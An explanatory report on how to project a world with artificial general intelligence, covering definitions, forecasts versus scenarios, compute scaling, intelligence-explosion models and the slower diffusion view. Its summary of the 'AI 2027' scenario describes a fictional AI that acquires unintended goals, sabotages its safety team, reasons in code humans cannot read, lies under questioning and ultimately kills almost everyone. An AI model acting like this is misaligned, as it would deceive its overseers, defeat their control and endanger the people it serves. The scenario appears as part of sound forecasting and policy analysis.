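# Projecting a world with artificial general intelligence when its pace and breakthroughs are unknown

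## What is being projected, and what is unknown

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. The idea is about as old as computer science. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, says that over the past decade AGI went from far-fetched speculation to something that many of the largest AI organisations hope to build within ten years. A world with AGI means the economy, institutions and daily life that follow once machines can do most of the thinking people are now paid to do. Governments want projections of that world early, because schools, tax systems and defence plans take years to change. Those projections depend on how fast AI improves, which discoveries are still missing, and what people mean by AGI.

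### What counts as AGI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines artificial general intelligence in its founding charter by its performance on most economically valuable work. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for the US research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues adopt a similar definition but concede that it doesn't specify which tasks count or how many make up "most". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers, set a numerical threshold, requiring machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

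Other surveys set the bar higher. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This includes physical work, so a system that could do all of a country's desk work would be AGI by the economic definition but wouldn't meet this one until a robot could also wire a new house. A machine that outperformed every tax lawyer at ten times the price wouldn't meet it either. Grace and colleagues also asked about "full automation of labour", when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

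In the newest round of the survey, answered in December 2024, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The two dates should be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues had found a similar gap a year earlier and could not explain it. One of their guesses was that respondents had answered the occupation question as if it asked when machines would actually take over the jobs, although both questions told them to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment. (They disclose that language models drafted most of their text and people checked it.) If specialists can confuse feasibility with adoption, a minister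 reading a headline date is likely to do so too.

The definition of AGI affects what world is projected as well as when it arrives. If AGI means AI that does most cognitive work, electricians and nurses still have jobs, and the physical economy limits how fast everything else can grow. If it means machines that can do every job, the main question is how people will get an income. Sarma and colleagues describe war games from 2024 in which participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

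Some researchers doubt that AGI has a threshold to cross. Their best evidence is that AI ability is "jagged", meaning that a system can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, divides human cognition into ten domains and scores AI systems against a well-educated adult. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when the paper came out, scored 57% overall, but it was strong in knowledge-based domains and severely weak at storing long-term memories. Two systems with the same total score could therefore suit quite different jobs. One remedy collected in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) is to grade depth (how well a system performs compared with people) separately from breadth (how many kinds of task it covers).

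Other objections concern the concept of AGI itself. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that "human level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in talent, schooling and tools. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human intelligence is itself specialised, and cites the "No Free Lunch" theorem, by which no single learning method works best on every possible problem. The theorem is sound but has little bearing on the economic definition, because employers pay for work on only a small share of all possible problems, and a machine need only handle those.

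The problem with comparing AI to humans is harder to dismiss. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recalls that when a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, the two sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, and 22% of them held that AGI already exists. The sample is tiny, but all the respondents were judging the same systems. It seems safer to treat AGI as a range of abilities that AI reaches unevenly, job by job, and to state which abilities each projection assumes. Some of the abilities that matter most to governments, such as breaking into computer networks, may arrive well before anything that deserves to be called AGI.

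### An accountant's work, in three stages

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events that people often conflate: a capability exists, organisations use it widely, and society changes because of it. These events can be far apart, as the example of an accountant's job shows.

Suppose an AI company runs a trial in which its system closes a mid-sized firm's monthly books, matches invoices to payments, drafts the tax return and flags entries that look wrong, all as well as a qualified accountant and for less money. The capability now exists, perhaps only inside the AI company, but nobody has lost a job. Even the claim of capability needs care, because a trial covers only the parts of the work that an examiner can mark. This one does not show whether the system would notice that a client was lying.

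Before the system can be widely used, accounting firms have to connect it to their clients' ledgers, insurers have to decide whether to cover its mistakes, and regulators have to decide whether an audit still needs a human signature. Switching might take a small online bookkeeper a week and a large audit firm years.

Social change shows up later still, in how many trainees the profession hires and what it pays them. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five imagined futures for testing policy. In one of them, Slow Burn, accountancy is among the worst-hit fields, but job losses still fall mostly on junior staff who do routine work. Displaced workers often take much lower-paid jobs in other careers, and a limited number of new jobs open in integrating and auditing AI.

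History gives no reliable estimate of the time between these stages. In the studies that Sarma and colleagues cite, productivity gains from electricity in US factories came two to four decades after the first adoption. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory around electric motors, so the comparison overstates AI's speed. However, a capable AI might help engineers install it, which electric motors could not do. An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

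### Forecast, projection and scenario

A forecast gives the likelihood of a defined event or value by a given date. A projection describes what would follow if certain assumptions held, with no claim that they will. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future. Planners use scenarios to test their plans and usually don't assign them probabilities.

AGI's effect on office jobs can be described in a forecast, a projection or a scenario, illustrated here with invented numbers. A forecast would be, "There is a 40% chance that by the end of 2032 an AI will match the median paid professional on 90% of a fixed list of office tasks." A projection would be, "If AI reaches that level in 2032 and firms adopt it as fast as they adopted cloud software, a third of today's office jobs will be gone by 2040." A scenario would be, "It is 2040. Machines have been able to do most office work for eight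 years, but the law still requires a human signature on audits and loans. Few people under twenty-five can find a job, although nearly all workers over forty have kept theirs."

Each is judged by a different test. Anyone can score the forecast at the end of 2032, but it takes many such forecasts to tell whether a forecaster's 40% is reliable. The projection is wrong if AI reaches the assumed level and firms adopt it at the assumed speed, but the jobs are still there. It isn't refuted if AI never reaches that level. The scenario is useful if it reveals that a pension plan depends on young people paying in, even if 2040 looks nothing like the scenario.

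Real studies mix forecasts and projections. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a survey in which 69 economists gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 an average probability of 14%, which is a forecast. They also estimated that under rapid progress, the share of US adults in work or looking for it would fall from about 61.9% now to 59.3% by 2030. This second figure is a projection because it assumes rapid progress. Reporting that economists expect 59.3% would leave out that condition, which they considered unlikely.

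### What drives progress

A modern AI system is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, using huge quantities of text, images or practice problems, until the system makes fewer errors. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes and, loosely, the chips that do it. Algorithms are the methods designers use to structure the function and make it learn from its errors.

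A better algorithm reaches the same result with less compute, so researchers multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency and call the product effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows each year by 1.5-fold from cheaper chips, 2.5-fold from higher spending and 3-fold from better algorithms. Together these make 11.25-fold, which they round down to ten. They warn that each factor is uncertain and that the errors multiply.

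Scaling laws are patterns, which researchers found by experiment, that relate compute to results. The simplest has the form L = a × C^(−b), where L is the system's error on its training task, C is compute, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. If b were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would cut the error by about 11%, and cutting the remaining error by another 11% would take ten times as much compute again.

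Scaling laws describe a system's error on tasks such as predicting the next word, but they don't show how low that error must be before the system can audit a bank. Genewein and colleagues call these laws highly predictive over a limited range, note cases where the simple versions fail, and leave open whether steady growth in effective compute brings linear or exponential growth in ability.

The best-known attempt to measure AI ability in everyday units is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by the time a skilled human needs. The Government Office for Science quotes a horizon of 12 hours for February 2026, which means that the AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. This does not mean that it can do a day and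 a half of ordinary office work unsupervised, because half the attempts fail and the tasks come from software engineering, where success is easy to check.

### Four unknowns

The pace of progress is unknown, and whether progress will need breakthroughs is a separate unknown. A breakthrough is a new method that gives AI an ability, or a rate of improvement, that more compute and small refinements would not have given by then. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the past decade's gains in algorithmic efficiency to the accumulation of many small changes. Their example of the rarer, larger kind is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Fast progress can therefore continue for years through refinements alone.

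A breakthrough can also follow a stall. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because developers lack compute, good data and better designs. They keep searching for a new design, and according to the outlook to 2040, a sudden success could catch institutions unprepared. A government might already have closed its AI unit, for example, because it took the slowdown as proof that AGI was not coming.

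Diffusion, the spread of a technology into firms, public services and daily life, is a third unknown, and political choice is a fourth. Two of the British scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, show how much these matter. In both, AI has roughly the same ability by 2030 and can do most tasks that a remote worker could. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of compute keep humans involved in most tasks, and the economy booms and creates many new roles. In Transformation Economy, firms take humans out of most tasks, large numbers of office workers lose their jobs, and much of the profit goes abroad. Both scenarios deliberately leave out any action by the UK government so that departments can test policies against them.

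### The end of 2026, and three views of what comes next

By late 2026 AI does much of the hands-on work of building AI, but people disagree about how much this speeds up AI progress. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) gathers figures from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the code it merged, and OpenAI reports that its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each human workday. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and judged that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October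 2026* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Models kept improving on tasks with checkable answers, but when they had to design new AI tests, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's and Google's usage data to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks.

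People predict very different futures from this record. Sarma and colleagues sort experts into "scaling maximalists", who expect current methods plus more compute and AI-assisted research to produce AGI by the early 2030s; "paradigm shift advocates", who think deep learning needs significant new ideas first; and "economic skeptics", who doubt that capability will quickly transform the economy. The grouping is useful, but the economic skeptics are answering a separate question, so one of them could accept the maximalists' date for AGI and still expect little economic change in the following decade.

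*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study that Anthropic published, compared the expectations of the company's staff with those of the US public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, against 5% of US workers. Yet the link between what people expected for their own job and what they expected for unemployment was very similar in both groups. Much of the disagreement between these two groups therefore seems to be about what AI will be able to do rather than what effects it will have. The balance may well be different among economists and AI researchers.

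Most projections take one of three views. The first is that AI that does AI research will speed up its own improvement and bring decades of change in a few years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that full automation of such research within the next few years should be taken seriously. The second is that, however capable AI becomes, it will spread only as fast as firms, laws and habits change, as happened with electricity and the computer. The third is that today's methods will stop short of AGI, so its date depends on discoveries whose timing nobody can predict.

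## The view that automated AI research brings rapid change

Some researchers expect AGI to transform the world within a few years of its arrival. They argue that because AI research is cognitive work, done mostly on computers, an AI that can do most cognitive work could also do AI research. Better AI would then speed up the research that produces better AI. This feedback loop would quickly take AI from human level to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans, or large organisations of humans, across most cognitive work. Superintelligent AI would do decades' worth of science in a few years and design the robots that rebuild industry.

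Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts months, or perhaps a year or two, which is too short for a legislature to pass a law and see whether it works. A slow takeoff lasts many years, so governments can respond to one stage before the next arrives. The speed of takeoff is separate from the date of AGI. For example, someone could expect AGI in 2045 and still think superintelligence would follow within a year.

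The most detailed version of the fast view is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and three co-authors. They predict that superhuman AI will have an impact over the next decade "exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution". In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson present the case for the feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that improves it. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss its consequences in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described a gentler version of the fast view in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024).

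The full argument depends on five claims: AI can take over AI research; this makes progress much faster; the gains continue until AI reaches superintelligence; superintelligence speeds up the rest of science; and industry can turn that science into goods at a similar pace. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is about one in three, which is high enough to matter to a finance ministry.

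### AI takes over the research

Kokotajlo and colleagues expect AI to master the coding in AI research before it masters having ideas, running experiments and deciding what to try next. Their first milestone is a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. They estimated when it would arrive partly by extending METR's time-horizon trend. They calculated that if the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI would be able to do, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person years.

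The second milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, also needs research taste, the judgement to choose which experiments are worth running. Taste is hard to train because the results of research decisions come back slowly and there are few examples to learn from. METR's staff found a similar skill missing when they asked current models to design new AI tests. In *AI 2027*, the company trains taste by giving its models a few hundred chips and a research problem, then rewarding whatever makes the most progress. This might work, since the company can test whether a new training method produces a better model. But in the same scenario the company fails to train honesty, because outside a narrow range of checkable questions nobody can tell honest answers from convincing ones. Much research judgement can't be checked either.

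Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains is how much AI is speeding up AI research. They add that AI companies are best placed to track this but may be reluctant to share what they find, for fear of competitors and regulators. A government that wanted early warning of a takeoff would therefore depend on these companies, which have the most to lose from disclosure.

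Kokotajlo and colleagues express the speed-up as a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would have made in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments to finish, but it excludes growth in compute. They attribute about half of all AI progress to that growth, and automated researchers do little to speed it up at first. A multiplier of ten therefore speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

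The main objection to this step is that testing new AI ideas takes chips. If a company added a million researchers but no computing power, most of them would be waiting to run their tests. The scenario allows for this. In March 2027 its leading company runs 200,000 copies of its model, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up thirtyfold, or 1.5 million coders, but algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold. By September the company has 300,000 copies, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about fifty times as fast, and the speedup in algorithmic progress reaches fiftyfold. Both sides agree that scarce compute would hold automated researchers back, but they disagree about how much. They are both guessing at the size of the effect, because nobody has observed a research effort that grew this much in so short a time.

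### Whether the loop speeds up or fades

Even a large speed-up could be temporary. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. The feedback loop keeps accelerating only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

A simple equation makes this precise. Suppose that software quality, S, which measures how much an AI gets out of a given amount of compute, grows as cumulative research effort, R, raised to some power r:

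S = R^r

To double S, researchers must multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. If AI does the research, the effort put in each month rises in proportion to S, so it doubles whenever S doubles. Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before.

The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes six months. The totals include that first doubling.

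| Value of r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 20 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 38 months | 55 months |
| 1 | the same | 5 years | no end |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 27 years | no end |

When r is above 1, an infinite number of doublings fits into a finite time. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and the date at which the quantity becomes infinite is the "singularity" of popular books about AI. No real process grows this way for long, because hardware limits how efficient any program can become, since signals take time to cross a chip, and some experiments must wait for the results of others. In an example from Kokotajlo and colleagues, if human researchers would have run out of possible improvements after five to ten years, AI researchers working a hundred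 times as fast would run out after 18 to 37 days. Progress would then stop, and how much it changed the world would depend on how far away the limits were.

Progress can still be rapid for a few years when r is below 1. If full automation makes research ten times as fast on the day it arrives, the first doubling takes about 18 days instead of six months. At r = 0.7, each doubling still takes longer than the last, but ten of them take less than three years instead of 27. For a government, the size of this initial speedup may matter as much as whether r is above or below 1.

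Estimating r means comparing past research effort with past improvement. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, tried two methods in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. The first used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and compared it with gains in efficiency. The central estimates of r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) were all above the threshold of 1, but the uncertainty was wide enough to include values below it.

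Their second method used OpenAI's staff and spending from 2022 to 2025. They estimated continuous annual growth rates of about 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency, and gave compute about two-thirds of the weight in research. Total research input therefore grew at about 1.15 a year. Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research input gives an r of about 0.96, just under the threshold.

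That calculation describes a period when staff and compute grew together. In a loop driven by software alone, the number of AI researchers would rise sharply while the stock of chips stayed roughly fixed. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, under a standard economic formula, this cuts the effective value of r by two-thirds, which puts all their estimates below 1. With their second estimate, a doubling of software quality would raise effective research effort by only about 26%, while the next doubling would need slightly more than twice the effort of the last. Each doubling would therefore take about 1.6 times as long as the one before, and progress would slow.

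One reply is that better software reduces the computing power many experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them. Another is that researchers rarely need large tests if methods that work in small ones reliably work in large ones. Ho and Whitfill accept that this is possible but note that proving a method at the scale of the biggest models still takes enough compute to train one. They also think their measures of effort may bias r downwards, because AI companies borrow ideas from universities, where effort has probably grown more slowly. Their equation also counts researchers but barely accounts for how clever they are. A million copies of a mediocre researcher might be unable to achieve what one brilliant researcher could, in which case growing intelligence would contribute more than the equation allows.

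Davidson and Tom Houlden built the best-known model of takeoff speed in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). It combines how much automation initially speeds up software progress, the value of r, and the distance to the ultimate limits of software. They let r range from 0.4 to 3.6. After running the model many times with different values, they estimated a 60% chance that more than three years' worth of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would. One reader objected that half the inputs to the estimated speed-up were guesses from five employees of AI companies, and worried that others would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. The objection seems fair, but it doesn't undermine the model's structure, which is still useful for identifying the quantities researchers should measure.

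Ho and Whitfill suggest an experiment to measure how much a shortage of compute slows AI research. An AI company or a funder could give teams of researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and compare their output. If teams with little compute did nearly as well as the others, the case for a fast takeoff would be much stronger.

### From superintelligence to science and factories

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. They worry that human institutions, working no faster than before, would have to make a century's worth of decisions about weapons, surveillance and who owns what in the same few years.

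Amodei expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. That is fast by historical standards but a good deal slower than the multipliers in *AI 2027*, because he takes seriously the objection that physical processes limit the speed of research. Cells would divide no faster for a superintelligent biologist, and a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks must run long enough for heart attacks to occur. He replies that scientists spend much of their time on the wrong experiments, and that better researchers would need fewer. This reply is strong for finding drug candidates but weaker for proving them safe over ten years of use, which takes ten years to observe.

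The same objection applies to industry, since factories take years to build. Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that governments turned car plants into aircraft plants in the Second World War, and that superintelligent managers could do something similar more quickly. They also point out that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, so a fully robotic economy might copy itself in under a year as long as raw materials held out, whereas the human economy takes about twenty years to double.

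A car factory, however, doesn't make more car factories. It relies on thousands of suppliers, and a self-copying economy would have to reproduce all of them, along with the mines and power stations behind them. The wartime comparison also depends on governments that wanted the conversion and had the power to order it. In the scenario, the United States and China fear each other's military build-up, so they create special economic zones where AI plans production and the usual regulations don't apply. Without that fear, getting planning permission alone might take longer than the whole takeoff.

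### The story from 2025 to 2030

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its models, Agent-1 to Agent-5. In 2025 AI agents do well in demonstrations but are unreliable at work. By early 2026 Agent-1 has made OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster, and later that year China starts to bring its AI companies into a single national effort. By the end of 2026 the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, the stock market has risen 30% and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

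Most of the scenario's events happen in 2027. In January Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress, and in February Chinese spies steal it. In March thousands of automated researchers help OpenBrain make two breakthroughs. One lets a model reason in an internal code that humans can't read, instead of in words. The other is a more efficient way to train a model on the results of its own long deliberations. Agent-3, which uses both, is a superhuman coder. By June AI has sped up algorithmic progress tenfold, and most of OpenBrain's human researchers have nothing useful to add. In July the company releases a cheap version of Agent-3 to the public, and firms almost stop hiring new programmers.

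In the scenario, Agent-4 arrives in September and is better than any human at AI research. Its training rewarded success at tasks far more than honesty, and it has picked up goals its makers never intended. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that it is sabotaging their work. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the press in October, and a joint committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival two months behind.

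In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4, and superintelligence exists by December 2027. Politicians come to depend on Agent-5's advice. People lose their jobs during 2028, but few complain because the economy grows very quickly and governments use that advice to handle the change well. By the end of the year, factories in the special zones are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems negotiate a peace deal and hand over to a joint successor, which secretly serves the AIs' interests. In 2030 that successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expansion.

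In the second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, questions the copies separately and catches them in contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can check. Safer-1 speeds up research only twentyfold, compared with seventyfold for Agent-4. To protect its lead over China, the US government forces the other American AI companies to sell most of their chips to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. By January 2028 Safer-2 is both more capable and trustworthy. Humans remain in control, but that control belongs to a small committee of technology executives and officials, including the President.

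The authors tested the story in about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than a hundred people. They describe their account of 2025 and 2026 as much better grounded than the rest because it mostly extends existing trends. They think the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times faster or slower, so that year of the story might take ten weeks or five years. The title suggests more confidence in the date than they had. When they published, they considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates were later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030.

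In this scenario, the feedback loop itself produces the two breakthroughs of March 2027, and if these particular ones fail, the authors expect something else to do the same job. The fast view can therefore hold even if AGI needs new ideas, as long as AI can do the research that finds them. It fails if AI needs a missing idea before it can do research at all, such as a way of learning from experience on the job, because the loop can't start until humans find that idea.

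Kokotajlo's team has since described a future it would prefer in *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of safety research. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the earlier scenario, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". So even the people best known for predicting a fast takeoff treat its speed as something governments could change.

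### Four routes to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues, at DeepMind, are more guarded than any of these writers, and they don't rest everything on the feedback loop. They describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, several of which could operate at once:

- scaling, in which developers give AGI much more compute;
- a paradigm shift, in which a new kind of AI design replaces today's;
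- collectives, in which large numbers of AI agents together achieve what no single one can;
- recursive improvement, which is the research feedback loop.

If the loop fades, the other three remain open, though progress would probably be slower. The loop can also work in part. AI that curates or writes training data for the next model is a weak form of it, and Genewein and colleagues say this is plausibly happening now.

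Genewein and colleagues discuss several frictions that could slow or stop progress. High-quality training data may run out, although models might replace it with data they generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. Extra compute may bring diminishing returns, and more advanced systems may cost far more to run. Today's methods may reach their natural limits by the end of the decade. Work that still needs people would become a bottleneck, although firms would also be keenest to automate that work. Growth in natural systems usually flattens into an S-shaped curve long before any singularity, and Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows where the flattening begins for automated AI research.

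They therefore conclude only that continued acceleration "cannot be ruled out", and they warn that a central estimate may be of little use to decision-makers when growth compounds, because small errors in the rate become enormous. If effective compute grew twentyfold a year instead of fivefold, for example, the difference after five years would be about a thousandfold. They also doubt that superintelligence could do everything its admirers hope for, and say it might not be able to cure ageing or restore the climate.

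Genewein and colleagues are more confident about "cognitive industrialisation", in which falling compute costs make large amounts of AI work widely affordable. This requires neither superintelligence nor a feedback loop. They conservatively estimate that cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms together cut the compute cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A small firm or a criminal gang could then afford work that only the richest AI companies can afford now, such as searching an entire operating system for security flaws. Genewein and colleagues consider some degree of cognitive industrialisation highly plausible even if the trends last only another five years and the best models stop improving.

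## The view that AI will spread as earlier technologies did

Cheap AI work changes an economy only once people use it, and on the second view of AGI that takes decades. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that firms, professions and laws will set the pace of change, and that people can keep control of AI as they have of other powerful tools. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor. They present this as their median expectation and attach no probabilities to it.

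Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have slow effects even if its capabilities keep improving rapidly. Interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they told these new readers that they might have misunderstood it. Neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. It has to be tested against how people and organisations use AI, because benchmark scores can't refute it.

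### From a new method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, developers build products with it, people start to use the products, and organisations and laws change to make better use of them. Narayanan illustrated these stages with software in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. The language model is the method and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps for themselves, and in the last stage software becomes highly personalised.

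AI products lag behind AI methods mainly because mistakes in the real world can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, but this took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. Tests can also mislead developers. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in testing. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its accuracy in testing came partly from cases doctors had already recognized.

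The next limit is how quickly people learn. They have to find out what a product is good for and when not to trust it, and then change their habits. Narayanan said in an interview with O'Reilly that the pace of adoption depends on how fast human behaviour changes and how fast organisations find new business models.

The last stage is the least predictable, because it often needs many parties to agree. US air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although its drawbacks are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor also compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on statistical methods that are decades old, partly because officials can inspect a simple formula more easily than a complex model. Regulation can slow this stage or speed it up. When the US aviation regulator set clear rules for small drones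 in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly.

These stages form a loop, because developers learn what to fix only when people use the product. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and privacy law or commercial caution may stop it from sharing the rest with an AI company. The loop may therefore have to run separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

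### Electric motors in the factory

The historical argument comes mostly from the economist Paul David, who studied electrification in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, and their share did not pass half until around 1920. The big productivity gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's station opened.

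In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners who switched to electricity at first replaced the engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of production instead of crowding them around a shaft. This change involved new buildings, different training and more freedom for workers to organise their tasks, and owners learned what worked by trial and error. Owners with serviceable steam plants also had good reason to wait until those wore out.

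The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a day, and it moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though those ten people are creating something valuable. Accountants would record a new machine as an investment, but they mostly don't record new routines and training that way. If the redesign later lets the same 100 workers make 120 units a day, measured productivity jumps. Plotted over time, the dip and the rise look like a J.

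The J-curve explains how a useful technology can leave productivity statistics flat for years, but a useless one would also leave them flat. Weak productivity figures in the first years of AI are therefore poor evidence of whether AI is useful. A government would learn more from checking whether the firms that reorganised earliest have begun to outperform other firms.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, applies the same reasoning to competition between countries in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). *Existential and/or Normal Technology* points out that Narayanan and Kapoor share the book's emphasis on diffusion. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in industries such as synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading economy because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries and trained many ordinary engineers to use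 them. A century later Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, while the United States used computers more widely. By this argument, a country without a leading AI company could still do well if its firms and public services were good at using AI. But Ding's cases all involve technologies that rivals could buy or copy. If the best AI sped up its own improvement and its owner kept it private, invention would matter much more.

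### How far AI has spread

A study found that 40% of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But the study also found that generative AI was used for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and estimated that it raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, or about a quarter of an hour's extra output for each hour of use. Computers were also expensive, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free, so counting users makes AI's spread look faster than it was. Counting the hours people spend using AI could understate its spread, now that AI agents can work for long periods unsupervised.

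User numbers also need care, because ChatGPT's early slowdown didn't last. In the year after its rapid start, it apparently grew only from 100 million users to 200 million. Narayanan and Kapoor took this as a sign that curious early users had signed up quickly and everyone else would follow more slowly. By October 2025, however, OpenAI was reporting 800 million users a week. Their better argument is about depth of use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. GPT-5 then began choosing automatically when to use these models, and their use rose dramatically. The episode supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people are slow to change their habits, but also shows that a better product can sometimes make the change for them.

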